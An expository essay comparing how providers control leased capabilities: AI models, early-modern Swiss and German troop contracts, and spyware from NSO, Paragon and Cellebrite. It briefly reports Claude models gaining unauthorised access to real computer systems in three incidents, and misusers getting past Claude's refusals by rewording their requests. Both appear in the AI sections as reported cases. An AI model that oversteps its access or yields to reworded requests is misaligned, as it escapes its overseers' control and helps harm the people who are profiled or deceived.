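# Customers who break the provider's rules: controlling the use of leased troops, technology, AI models and computing power

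## What it means to lease a capability and keep rules on its use

Owners can lease out armies, cloud services, AI models and computers, and they usually attach rules on how customers may use them. Customers sometimes break those rules. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, closed the account of a customer that was building a surveillance product. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the customer fed Claude social media posts by people in Iran and the Persian Gulf region, in batches of about 25, and had it sort the writers by location, demographic group and political leaning. The customer was, or worked for, S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean vendor of intelligence tools, and it probably meant to sell the product to clients in the Gulf. Anthropic's usage terms, the clauses and policies that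 set out what customers may not do, ban this kind of profiling.

### Leases, sales and hired staff

The New York State Senate's *Definitions and Index of Definitions*, part of the state's commercial code, defines a lease as a transfer of the right to possess and use goods for a set term in return for something of value, and it excludes sales. The party that leases the goods out keeps a "residual interest", which is its interest in them after the lease ends. A buyer, as the legal publisher Nolo explains, receives title and does not intend to return the goods. A seller may still have the buyer's promise about how the goods will be used, but it keeps no interest in them that would let it take them back.

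The New York statute covers movable goods, so neither hiring out a regiment nor providing access to an AI model is a lease in the legal sense. Both resemble one, though, because the customer directs the capability for a time while the provider still owns it or has a claim on it.

Leasing also differs from having the provider's own staff do the work. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, cite the economist Ronald Coase's description of employment as a long-term contract in which the employee agrees to follow the employer's orders. Had S2T hired a consultancy to study Gulf social media, the consultants would have answered to their own managers, who could have stopped the job at any step. Because S2T leased Claude instead, it gave the orders itself, batch after batch, with nobody at Anthropic in between. Foreign rulers who hired Swiss regiments were in much the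 same position.

### Customers, end users and misuse

The customer is the party that contracts for the capability and directs it. The end user, who uses it, may be someone else whom the provider has never heard of. Anthropic traced one account to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, an Istanbul technology company that sold access to an election-manipulation platform it had built with Claude. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and profiled voters in all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. Whoever bought the service needed no account with Anthropic. UNN's *You can lose access for insulting Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's usage policy formally covers people who use Claude inside another company's product. But a rule is hard to apply to someone whose name the provider does not know.

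BBS sold something it had made with Claude, while a reseller buys access to the capability itself and sells that access to others, with or without the provider's consent. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, resells Claude with Anthropic's approval through its Bedrock service. Anthropic's commercial terms, quoted in Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI’s access to Claude models*, forbid resale "except as expressly approved by Anthropic".

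Misuse means a use that the provider's terms forbid, by a customer or by an end user to whom the customer gave access. Theft of access is a separate problem, because the customer is a victim. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes the usual pattern, in which an intruder takes over someone's cloud identity, sends requests to AI models or sells the access to others, and leaves the account holder with the bill. Criminals whom Anthropic connects to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack further organisations. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's machines, and the key is the password that identifies the customer. A thief and a dishonest customer can look alike to the provider at first, since both use a valid account.

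A product can also do harm when the customer has asked for nothing forbidden, and rules for customers do little to prevent this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* treats misuse and "autonomous misbehavior" as separate dangers. The company had reported in July 2026 that Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents.

A provider may also dislike some uses that it has not forbidden. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. Tom's Guide reports in *Claude is cracking down on abusive users* that a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Anthropic's models did not take effect until November 12, 2026. For about fifteen months, Claude could end a conversation over conduct that this rule did not yet cover.

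### Who decides the cases nobody foresaw

No provider can list in advance every use it will later object to. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (Ellingsen, Persson and Persson, 2016) explains the main idea, which is that parties who cannot write down what should happen have to settle who will decide when they disagree.

Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into two kinds. Specific rights are the ones the contract spells out. All others are residual rights of control, which belong to the asset's owner. In their example, a publisher hires a printer to produce a certain number of copies of a book. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't cover a second print run. The printer owns the press, so the printer decides whether to print more. The two will probably strike a deal, but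 the printer gets better terms because it can refuse. Grossman and Hart add in a footnote that the right to audit may sometimes be a residual right too. If so, the owner of a machine also has the better claim to inspect how it has been used.

In July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over whether OpenAI had broken the rules for using Claude. Anthropic's terms barred customers from using Claude to build a competing product, and OpenAI, a direct competitor, had connected Claude to its internal tools to compare it with its own models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI’s Access to Claude Model* reports that Anthropic's spokesman said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools, and called this a direct violation. OpenAI's communications chief replied that evaluating rival systems is standard in the industry. Both may have been right, but Anthropic controlled the access,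 so its reading of the terms took effect at once. Anthropic also decided what to exempt, and it continued to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

Grossman and Hart assume that the parties can renegotiate freely after something unforeseen happens. A provider with a vast number of customers cannot do that with each of them, so the initial allocation of control tends to last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that when bargaining over personal data costs too much, the law's choice of who controls unforeseen uses determines the outcome. Very large customers can bargain. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", a term that would let the customer decide on every legal use that nobody had foreseen.

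Leaving control with the provider also has a drawback. Ellingsen, Persson and Persson note that the party with fewer decision rights has less reason to invest. A company is in that position when it builds its business on a model whose developer can reinterpret the terms.

Even a contract with no gaps would leave the problem of moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears part of the cost. The textbook example is an insured driver who grows careless. Ellingsen and colleagues explain that moral hazard requires the parties' interests to conflict and one party to be unable to fully observe what the other does. Leasing easily meets both conditions. *Moral Hazard in Leasing Contracts* (Schneider, 2010) compared New York taxi drivers who leased their cabs long-term with drivers who owned theirs, and attributed a sizable fraction of the lessees' accidents, driving violations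 and failed vehicle inspections to moral hazard. Because reckless drivers may prefer to lease, Schneider also followed drivers who switched from leasing to owning, to compare the same people under both arrangements.

A customer leasing an AI model probably has less reason to be careful than a driver leasing a taxi, because a driver who crashes may get hurt. If S2T had finished its product, most of the harm would have fallen on the people it profiled and some on Anthropic's reputation, while S2T risked losing an account.

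### The provider's three powers

Once the lease has begun, a provider can act on these problems in three ways. It can instruct, by setting limits on what the capability will do and changing them as the provider learns more. It can observe how the customer uses the capability. It can also revoke the capability, in whole or in part. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer that hosts its own model can do, and the measures fit the same three categories. Updating safeguards is instruction. Monitoring usage, detecting anomalies and investigating abuse are observation. Rate limits, closing accounts and discontinuing the model are revocation of varying severity.

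How much of this the provider keeps depends on how the capability reaches the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) arranges AI models on a scale from fully closed to fully open, according to what outsiders can access. Ranking the forms of delivery by what the provider keeps gives a similar order, though one in the middle is hard to place.

| Form of delivery | Instruct | Observe | Revoke |
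|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own API | At any time | Yes, unless it has agreed not to | At once |
| Model sold through another company's cloud | Yes, partly through the cloud company | Mainly the cloud company | Through the cloud company |
| Copy on the customer's isolated network | Only before delivery | No | Only by withholding new versions |
| Bare rented computers | By contract only | The account and the bill, little else | By switching the machines off |
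| Downloaded weights | By licence, and by training that users can undo | No | No |

A hypothetical advertising agency leases a model to sort customers' comments about a soft drink. A government ministry then hires the agency to sort 50,000 posts by each author's town and political leaning, a use the provider's terms forbid. At 25 posts per request, the job takes 2,000 requests.

On the provider's own API, every request passes through systems the provider runs. Any single request looks much like market research, and the pattern is visible only when someone compares many requests. For this reason, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default when customers use its most capable models, according to its *Covered Models*. It can also tighten the filters that screen requests and close the agency's account the same afternoon.

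Observation is the power that customers resist. Banks, hospitals and others with confidential data objected to the 30-day retention of records, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced an alternative that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage and sends automated warnings to the customer's own staff. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring without keeping prompts, according to Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Warnings to the customer work well against a thief or a rogue employee, but if the agency's directors accepted the ministry's job themselves, the warnings would reach the people who ordered the misuse. The filters that act on each request as it arrives would still apply.

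The agency can also lease the same model through a cloud company such as AWS. On its Bedrock service, AWS runs its own copy of each model in accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees neither logs nor prompts. Anthropic made an exception for its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026. Customers had to let AWS pass their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them, as InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported. Since November at the latest, AWS has stored the traffic and done any human review itself, without sharing the traffic with the developer, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the documentation for AWS's European cloud. So AWS would be the one to notice the 2,000 requests, ask the agency to explain them and perhaps suspend it.

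Revocation through a cloud can still be quick, even though Anthropic had to rely on AWS to carry it out for Fable 5 on Bedrock. Three days after the model appeared there, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off every user, citing a US export control directive, and access ended.

Suppose next that the provider installs a copy of the model on a network with no outside connection. The copy retains some of the provider's restrictions, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. Claude balked at several steps of the Malaysian operation, although the operators got further by rewording their requests. But nobody outside the network can see or stop the 2,000 requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into the models it supplies to the Pentagon and no "kill switch" for them. If the provider learns of the ministry's job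 from a newspaper, it can refuse to deliver the next version.

With bare rented computers, known as infrastructure as a service, the provider owns the machines and the agency runs whatever software it likes on them, including a model from somewhere else. The provider knows who holds the account and how many machines are running, but ordinarily it does not know that they are sorting people by politics. One criminal in Anthropic's September 2026 report used ten AWS machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. From the outside, bulk downloading and scanning could look like security research. The provider can shut the machines off at any moment, which the supplier of an isolated copy cannot do, so a provider that cares most about revocation would rank rented computers higher. However, it sees very little that would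 give it a reason to shut them off.

The last case is downloaded weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that the developer loses all control over a copy the agency downloads and runs on its own computers. The agency can then remove the model's refusals and pass the result to the ministry. A licence may still forbid the job, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes from the alleged military use of Meta's models that such terms give little practical security. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the remaining checks lie with the platforms that distribute the weights and the firms that run the model for others. An agency with its own machines doesn't need a hosting firm, and it needs the platform only until the download finishes.

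## Leased troops: limits on their use and how rulers broke them

Between 1450 and 1850, one to two million Swiss soldiers and probably even more Germans served foreign powers, according to Wilson's *Subsidy treaties and troop contracts*. The study covers nearly 1,000 agreements between the rulers who hired troops and the Swiss cantons, German princes and individual officers who provided them. Providers often limited where their troops could fight and against whom. Supervising a regiment abroad was about as hard as supervising an AI model on an isolated network, although the canton or prince usually knew the officers. No court had authority over both sides. When a ruler ignored the limits, the provider could protest, stop sending recruits or order the troops home.

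### Four kinds of troop contract

Wilson sorts the agreements into four kinds. In an individual capitulation, a man enlisted in a foreign army on his own. A regimental capitulation supplied a whole unit, which became a lasting part of the customer's army. Auxiliary conventions were closer to ordinary leases, because a prince lent out complete units for a campaign or a war and expected them back. Under a subsidy treaty, the customer paid part of the cost of another ruler's army, which did not always come under the customer's command.

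| Contract | Usual provider | Usual length | Return expected | Right of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual capitulation | The soldier himself | 3 to 8 years | At the end of his term | No |
| Regimental capitulation | Canton, prince or officer | More than 10 years | No | Rare, except for the Swiss |
| Auxiliary convention | Prince or other ruler | One campaign or war | Yes | Usual |
| Subsidy treaty | Prince or other ruler | One campaign or war | Yes, if the troops left at all | Usual |

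Swiss regiments were an awkward mixture. The customer meant to keep them for good, while the cantons reserved the right to take them back.

A canton could claim that right only if it was a party to the contract. Under an official capitulation, the canton was a party, organised the recruiting and, at least at first, appointed the commander. A private capitulation was a contract between a foreign ruler and an officer. Wilson notes in *Foreign Military Labour in Early Modern Europe* (2024) that officers who signed without their canton's permission got much worse terms.

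### How a capitulation worked

*From Private Entrepreneurship to State Monopoly* (Depreter, 2024) covers Dutch contracts for Swiss soldiers from 1693 to 1829. The earliest, called private capitulations, treated each company as its captain's business. The Dutch lent most captains 6,000 livres without interest to raise a company of 200 men, and recovered the loan by withholding 250 livres a month from the company's pay for two years. The captain supplied clothes and weapons and paid to replace casualties.

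A captain who kept his company near full strength also received the pay of 27 extra soldiers, about 437 livres a month at the going rate of 16 livres 4 sous each. The bonus fell by half when the company shrank below 175 men and disappeared below 165. A captain therefore lost money when his men left, whether or not his canton supported the war.

The Dutch paid the companies three times a month. Captains chose their junior officers with the lieutenant-colonel's approval. In larger units, the lieutenant-colonel chose the captains with the approval of Lord Albemarle, a favourite of William III who was general over all Swiss troops in Dutch service. The companies kept their own courts, as Swiss troops did elsewhere, and no canton held any of these powers.

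### The French alliance and the invasion of 1672

France was the cantons' largest customer. Their alliance, dating from 1521, let the king recruit 6,000 to 16,000 men. In return, according to Depreter, the cantons received the right to recall their troops, a regular subsidy regardless of how many men they supplied, exemptions from tolls and access to French salt. France also paid personal pensions to officers' families, as retainers or bribes. The alliance was defensive, so the regiments were supposed to protect the king's own lands. Contemporaries called it "transgression" when a king used them to attack someone else.

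After renewing the alliance in 1663, Louis XIV also tried to get around it by hiring "free companies", which captains raised privately on cheaper terms. In January 1666 the Swiss Diet, the assembly of the cantons' envoys, condemned such deals and threatened to punish the officers who made them.

In August 1671, while preparing to attack the Dutch Republic, Louis XIV contracted with Bern for a regiment of 12 companies, each of 200 men. His agent Peter Stuppa, a Swiss officer, arranged a similar regiment with several other cantons in February 1672. The Dutch also sought Swiss troops, and on March 29 they concluded a private capitulation, a contract to hire soldiers. Louis declared war eight days later. In June his army, which included Swiss troops, crossed the Rhine and occupied three Dutch provinces. Stuppa's regiment helped to take Utrecht and garrisoned the city until November 1673. The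 Dutch gave up on their own Swiss contract in July 1672, because Holland would not pay for it and the French had already invaded.

The Dutch then sent an envoy, Abraham van Malapert, to the Diet at Baden to complain that Swiss soldiers were invading their country and that Louis had recruited some of them for the war after it had begun. According to Müller von Friedberg's *Chronologische Darstellung der eidgenössischen Truppenüberlassungen an auswärtige Mächte*, a 1793 Swiss history of these contracts, the Diet saw so little legal merit in the complaint that only the Protestant cantons ordered their men to withdraw. Müller von Friedberg attributes their order to goodwill towards the Dutch, who were fellow Protestants, rather than to any duty.

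He does not record that any soldier obeyed. When the war ended in 1678, 25,400 Swiss were serving Louis, including 40 free companies. That was far more than the 16,000 the alliance allowed for, but Louis had gone on recruiting, so new recruits could have replaced some who left. Bern's own regiment, which the order must have covered, is better evidence. It stayed in French service and left only much later, under the name of Ernst. Some individuals may have gone home, but the Protestant cantons evidently did not get their troops back.

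The cantons were not consistent either. In 1676 the officer David von Wattenwyl raised 2,400 men in Zurich and Bern to fight for the Dutch, without official recognition from either canton. Müller von Friedberg writes that nobody would have expected this after the order to withdraw from the French side.

Malapert had a reasonable case that the invasion was a transgression, since Louis had started the war. But a clause limiting troops to defensive use restrains a customer only if the provider is willing to say that the customer has attacked. The owner of a leased machine can decide alone that a customer has broken the terms, whereas the cantons had to agree with one another first. Most of them did not object, so Louis could carry on.

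### Tighter terms after Malplaquet

In 1685 Louis XIV ended the toleration of Protestants in France, and several Protestant Swiss officers left his service. The Dutch envoy Petrus Valckenier recruited some of them in 1693 and 1694. They promised to serve "wherever and against whomever required", as Depreter puts it, except against their own canton. Because the contracts did not distinguish defence from attack, the Dutch could hardly break them by using the troops to attack.

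The cantons had little say in this. Bern did not acknowledge the companies its officers raised. Zurich had tried to stop the recruiting with punishments and failed, so it accepted its captains' contract. In exchange, the Dutch made a vague promise to speak up for Zurich's trade and grain supplies at the imperial court in Vienna.

Swiss regiments in French and Dutch pay fought each other at the battle of Malplaquet on September 11, 1709. Gabriel von May of Bern commanded a regiment on the Dutch side, and his relative Hans Rudolf von May fought for the French. Depreter argues that the uproar over the battle gave the cantons a strong reason to recognise regiments already serving abroad, because recognition would give the cantons back some control. Bern and the Grisons, a federation of Alpine communities allied with the Swiss, sent envoys to The Hague and negotiated treaties there. After the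 Napoleonic wars, the new Kingdom of the Netherlands went further and signed detailed contracts with the cantons for 11,997 men.

| | Private contracts, 1693–94 | Bern's terms, 1712–14 | Cantonal contracts, 1814–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden service | Against the home canton | Overseas, or any transport by sea, except to defend England | On ships, outside Europe, against the homeland and preferably against other Swiss |
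| Right of recall | None, except for one captain | Bern, for all its troops | The canton, if it refunded the equipment |
| Who chose captains | The lieutenant-colonel, with the general's approval | Bern, within a time limit | The king, from candidates the canton or colonel proposed |
| Who judged soldiers | Swiss courts | Swiss courts, under Dutch military law | The king's courts |

In the 1690s only one captain, Jacques François de Goumoëns of Bern, had a right to leave, which he reserved so that he could help his homeland if it came under threat. By 1814 the cantons could recall their troops for a civil war as well as a foreign attack.

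The limits on use grew stricter over this period, while the cantons lost some of their control over the daily running of the regiments. In the 1690s, Swiss courts judged Swiss soldiers by Swiss custom. By 1814, Swiss soldiers served under the king's military law, carried a flag with the royal arms and wore clothing from the Dutch war ministry. Depreter calls it a paradox that the regiments became more Dutch while the cantons' claims on them grew. The two changes may simply have been a trade, in which the king got regiments that worked like the rest of his army and the cantons got longer lists of forbidden uses.

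A limit in one contract did not always carry over into the next. In 1748 the Dutch signed capitulations with three more Swiss officers, and none of these contracts repeated Bern's ban on overseas service. At least some of the officers' companies were to serve on the same conditions as the Bern regiment, so an officer could perhaps have argued that the ban still applied.

The Grisons had weaker terms than Bern, since they could recall only the officers. In 1717 the Dutch disbanded five of the Grisons regiment's ten companies to save money and ignored the protests of the Grisons authorities. Wilson's *‘Mercenary’ contracts as Fiscal-Military Instruments* uses the case to show how little control a provider had once its regiment joined another army. The cut may not have been a breach, however. Depreter finds that the treaty of 1713 had accepted such reductions in principle. In 1726 the Dutch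 wanted to triple the remaining companies from 50 men to 150, and the Grisons readily found the recruits.

The contracts of 1814–16 had the clearest limits, but there was little time to see whether they worked. The Dutch dismissed their last Swiss units in 1829.

### Stating a purpose or listing places

The French alliance limited troops by purpose, as did a capitulation that the emperor's envoy signed in 1702 for two Swiss regiments totalling 2,160 men. According to Zurlaubiana Acta Helvetica's *Reglement und Kapitulation für zwei vom Kaiser begehrte eidgenössische Regimenter*, the men were to secure Austria's western territories, including towns on the Rhine next to Switzerland. A stated purpose rules out uses that nobody thought to mention, but it leaves room for argument, because a general could plausibly say that attacking an army fifty miles away helped secure those towns.

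Other providers listed places where their troops could not be sent. In 1704, during the War of the Spanish Succession, Hesse-Darmstadt provided a regiment to Celle, another German principality. The fighting had spread to regions with a reputation for disease, so Hesse-Darmstadt's envoy obtained a clause against sending the men to Spain, Portugal, Italy, Hungary or Poland. Anyone could tell whether a regiment was in Portugal, so a breach would have been hard to deny. But the clause did not limit how Celle used the regiment in other countries.

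In the most notorious troop contracts of the period, Britain hired soldiers from several German princes in the 1770s to fight the American rebels. People came to call all these soldiers Hessians, after Hesse-Kassel, and critics accused the princes of selling their subjects. Wilson's study of the treaties finds that they expressly included service in America, so Britain did not breach them by sending the men there. As with other auxiliaries, the princes kept control of discipline and promotions, and Britain decided where the troops fought.

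Providers limited the use of their troops to protect what they themselves cared about. Hesse-Darmstadt wanted to protect its soldiers' health, and Bern wanted its troops close enough to recall. The Americans were not party to the Hessian treaties, and a landgrave of Hesse-Kassel who wanted to hire out his army had no reason to add a clause for their benefit. His family was also one of the few providers that made large sums from hiring out troops. Most princes earned less than they hoped and did it mainly for political advantage.

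### The regiments in Naples

In 1848, Swiss regiments were still serving the king of Naples under capitulations with several cantons, and they helped him put down the movement for a constitution that broke out that year. Switzerland had just become a federal state with a democratic constitution, and many Swiss were ashamed of this. On June 20, 1849, the Federal Assembly declared the capitulations incompatible with the country's political principles. It banned recruiting throughout the country and told the Federal Council, the Swiss government, to negotiate an end to the capitulations, but it did not order the regiments home.

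In November 1850 the Federal Council asked the assembly to drop the decree. Diplomatic Documents of Switzerland (1990) reprints the reply of a committee minority that wanted to keep the decree. The government had estimated possible compensation at 1,476,000 francs a year plus a single payment of 1,232,000 francs. It also warned that thousands of returning soldiers would struggle to make a living, and said that the men felt bound by their oath to the king and that the negotiations had failed.

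The minority called the compensation a "great phantom". Under the capitulations, it argued, the king alone would have to compensate the regiments if the contracts ended early. It also pointed out that the government had contradicted itself by predicting, in the same message, that very few soldiers would return. As for the oath, the troops had sworn loyalty to the Neapolitan constitution and then, a few months later, to the king in person.

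In discussing the soldiers' pensions, the minority's report also said that the Confederation had "no means of coercion", meaning that the king could refuse to pay them whether the capitulations ended immediately or ran their full term. This was not an admission that Switzerland could not control the regiments. The Federal Council did say that it was powerless to enforce the decree of 1849, but the minority did not believe it and replied that the government could be very powerful when it wanted to be.

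Even the minority did not expect that ending the capitulations would bring the troops home. It said that soldiers who stayed would be making a regrettable individual choice, but would no longer be fighting in Switzerland's name. This aim was modest but realistic, because a provider can withdraw its consent to a use even when it cannot stop it.

The National Council, the lower house, voted 49 to 46 to maintain the decree. The Council of States rejected the minority's proposal by 24 to 16. Because the chambers could not agree, the decree and the capitulations stayed in force. The Neapolitan government itself disbanded the regiments in the late 1850s, after a mutiny.

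### Why recall was weak

Recall could fail because a provider never gave the order, or because the troops did not follow it.

Money discouraged providers from recalling their troops. A canton that recalled its regiments from France risked its salt supply, its merchants' privileges and its leading families' pensions. The European Fiscal-Military System project's *A profitable partnership* describes how Louis XIV used these benefits in 1715. After Bern refused to give back land it had won from the Catholic cantons, he made a new alliance with those cantons alone, and the Protestant cantons lost their share of French patronage. When a revolutionary crowd and the French National Guard killed more than 500 of the king's Swiss guards in Paris in August 1792, the French ambassador urged his government to keep up the pensions and salt deliveries so that the cantons would not break off the alliance.

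Religion explains the split of 1672 better than pensions do. The Protestant cantons sided with the Dutch and the Catholic ones did not, even though Protestant Bern also belonged to the French alliance and had signed a new contract with Louis only a year earlier. The split also meant that Louis risked little by ignoring the order, since he could lose every Protestant company and still have most of his other Swiss troops.

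Some providers did not want their troops back. Wilson notes that many could not afford to maintain a regiment at home, so recall would have left them with hundreds of armed men and no money to pay them. The Federal Council later had a similar worry about jobless soldiers from Naples. Under the refund clause of 1814, recall also meant paying for uniforms and muskets.

Probably the greatest obstacle to a recall was that the officers had to carry out the canton's order. A captain who marched his company home lost his bonus, his position and whatever he had spent on equipment. His men were under the customer's military law, so those who left without the customer's permission risked punishment as deserters. Swiss officers did leave France after 1685, but they acted on their own convictions, and the Dutch were ready to hire them. The Dutch gave one of them, Jean de Sacconay, a yearly pension and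 the prospect of keeping part of his loan, in view of what he had lost in France. No canton offered its officers anything comparable for obeying a recall.

A canton's orders also had little effect on soldiers from elsewhere. Dutch contracts between 1714 and 1748 required only two-thirds of a company to be Swiss. The contracts of 1814–16 allowed only Swiss recruits, apart from medical staff and technicians. In the army of Savoy in 1721, only a fifth of the soldiers in the "Swiss" units came from Switzerland, and most of the others were Germans.

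Distance made leased troops harder to control. In 1786 the duchy of Württemberg hired out a regiment to the Dutch East India Company. Of the 3,200 men who served in it over 22 years, fewer than 200 had come home by the time it disbanded in 1808. Bern's ban on sea transport makes sense because it kept its regiment close enough to recall. Distance mattered less in 1672, when the troops were a few weeks' march away.

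Customers also tried to prevent rulers from recalling their troops. During the War of the Spanish Succession, Britain and the Dutch Republic deliberately divided large German contingents among several theatres of war, because a prince whose regiments were scattered across Europe could not easily threaten to withdraw them all to get better terms. German princes repeatedly tried to keep their troops together under their own generals, but they usually failed.

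Even a great power could lose control of troops it had lent. The Anglo-Scottish Brigade served the Dutch almost continuously from 1586 to 1782. Its officers held their commissions from the British king, so the brigade was formally only on loan, but in practice Britain needed Dutch consent to use it. The arrangement became impossible when the two countries went to war in 1780, and the brigade disbanded two years later.

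Providers had more success controlling troops they had not yet sent. Regiments constantly lost men to death, illness and desertion, and the customer needed the provider's permission to recruit replacements openly. Between 1717 and 1740, Swiss cantons refused 133 of the Prussian army's 494 requests to recruit and postponed at least 30 more. The federal ban of 1849 relied on the same power, because a regiment that cannot replace its losses eventually disappears. But refusals worked slowly, and customers could get around them by recruiting in secret or filling the ranks with other nationalities, as Savoy did.

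## Spyware, cloud and satellite services used against the supplier's terms

Companies that provide spyware, cloud storage or satellite internet can usually cut a customer off remotely, because the service depends on systems they still run. A Swiss canton had less control, since it could order its regiment home but could not make the men march. The companies first have to learn what the customer is doing, however, and this is often harder than it was for the cantons. Louis XIV's invasion of the Dutch Republic was public knowledge, whereas a government that hacks a journalist's phone tries to keep it secret.

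### NSO Group's contracts and reviews

The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, spyware that infects a phone without the owner's knowledge and lets the operator read its messages. NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* requires customers to use its products only to prevent and investigate serious crimes, including terrorism, and forbids using them to violate human rights. In 2021 the company had 60 customers in 40 countries. Of these, 51% were intelligence agencies, 38% law enforcement and 11% military, according to Deccan Herald's *NSO Group flagged misuse risk of its spyware before Pegasus row erupted*. As in the Swiss contracts, the limit on purpose is open to argument, because a government that regards its critics as terrorists can claim to be keeping to the terms.

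NSO also refuses some sales. Between May 2020 and April 2021 it turned down about 15% of potential Pegasus deals over human rights concerns, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Has NSO phone hacking co. finally gone transparent?*

After a sale, NSO sees little of what the customer does. When Human Rights Watch (2022) asked about the targeting of one of its employees, NSO replied that without the customer's cooperation it could review only metadata (records of the system's use, not the data it collected), which was not enough to determine whether misuse had occurred. NSO's general counsel, Chaim Gelfand, told a European Parliament inquiry that the company suspends a customer who won't cooperate and then ends the contract. But he also said that NSO loses access to the data it needs for an investigation once the contract ends. A government that has misused Pegasus can therefore keep the evidence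 from NSO by refusing to cooperate, though it will lose the service.

Outsiders learned more in 2021 without customers' cooperation. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes how more than 80 journalists worked for months on a leak of over 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. A listed number was not proof of hacking, so forensic tests were needed. Amnesty International's Security Lab examined the phone of Hatice Cengiz, the fiancée of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and found that it had been hacked a few days after his death. NSO wrote to the reporters that nobody had used its technology to monitor Khashoggi or the relatives they had asked about. By its later account to Human Rights Watch, NSO could have known this only with the customer's cooperation.

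NSO does end some contracts. *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, a TechCrunch article of January 2026, collects the figures from the company's annual reports. In 2022 and 2023 NSO suspended or terminated six government customers, losing $57 million in revenue. That was about a tenth of its customers if it still had around 60. In 2024 it opened three investigations. It cut ties with one customer and kept another on condition of human rights training, monitoring and more information about how the customer used the system. It did not explain the outcome of the third. The newest report gives no such figures.

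NSO named none of these customers, so nobody outside the company can check whether it dropped the worst offenders. Amnesty International (2021) had already complained that NSO gave few details about how it investigated or what it would accept as a "well-founded report" of misuse.

### Paragon's break with Italy

Paragon, a rival founded in Israel and now American-owned, tried to set itself apart from companies like NSO. It said it sold its Graphite spyware only to democratic countries, and its terms forbade using it against journalists or members of civil society. This rule is clearer than NSO's, since it is usually easier to tell whether a target is a journalist than whether an investigation concerns a serious crime.

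According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italy*, WhatsApp said in early 2025 that it had found about 90 people, including journalists and activists, whom Paragon's customers had targeted. One was Francesco Cancellato, editor of the Italian news site Fanpage. WhatsApp has also won a court judgment against NSO.

Paragon and the Italian authorities disagree about who ended Italy's contract and whether Italy had broken its terms. A person familiar with the matter told the Guardian that Paragon first suspended the contract as a precaution, then ended it after determining that Italy had broken the terms. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Spyware company Paragon Solutions ends contract with Italy* reproduces that account. Days later the Italian government denied that anyone had withdrawn a contract. A parliamentary committee then reported that Italy's two intelligence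 agencies had themselves suspended their use of Graphite on February 14 and later ended the contracts. According to the Reuters Institute's *Two Italian journalists’ phones were infiltrated with spyware*, the committee concluded that the agencies had kept to the terms and suggested there was no evidence to confirm that Graphite had infected Cancellato's phone.

Paragon said it had offered the government and parliament a way to find out whether anyone had used its system against Cancellato. The Italians declined, so Paragon ended the contracts. Il Sole 24 Ore's *What is the Paragon case and what is happening* reports that Italian intelligence considered an audit of the system's logs unacceptable. According to sources in TechNadu's *Spyware Maker Paragon Cuts Ties with Italian Government Amid Graphite Scandal*, officials objected because the audit would have exposed sensitive data.

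Paragon's offer suggests that the company could not read the logs without the customer's permission. If so, it's hard to see how it could have determined in February that Italy had broken the terms, unless it relied on WhatsApp's findings or treated the refusal as an admission. The agencies may have had a legitimate reason to refuse, because their logs would also reveal lawful targets. But the contract ended without Paragon seeing the records, the same outcome Gelfand had described for NSO.

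Outsiders again supplied the evidence in the case of Paragon's spyware. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found that someone had used it against European journalists, according to the Associated Press' *US-backed Israeli company's spyware used to target European journalists, Citizen Lab finds*. Italian prosecutors later confirmed the targeting of activists and a journalist. Traces on a phone can identify the spyware without revealing which government operated it.

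### Cellebrite's suspension in Serbia

Cellebrite makes tools that police use to unlock a phone they already hold and copy its contents. In February 2024 Serbian police pulled over the investigative reporter Slaviša Milanov, took him to a station and confiscated his phone while they questioned him. They did not ask for his passcode or mention a search. Afterwards Milanov noticed that someone had switched off his data and Wi-Fi, so he took the phone to Amnesty's Security Lab. The Record reports that researchers there found traces of a Cellebrite product and of a new kind of spyware made in Serbia.

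Amnesty published its findings in December 2024, and Cellebrite (2024) replied on December 16 that it was investigating possible breaches of its licence agreement and might end its relationship with the agencies involved. Nine days later, Serbian authorities detained a student activist who had tried to attend a ruling-party rally. The SHARE Foundation's *Cellebrite halts use of its forensic tool in Serbia* (2025) reports that Amnesty later found evidence that Cellebrite's tool had been used on that phone too, so the company's investigation evidently had not deterred the police.

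On February 25, 2025, ten weeks after announcing the investigation, Cellebrite stopped the "relevant customers" from using its products "at this time". It named no agency, and the wording leaves open whether it will restore their access. Amnesty International's *Serbia* (2025) went further and called for a halt to all exports of surveillance and forensic technology to Serbia until the authorities had set up independent oversight.

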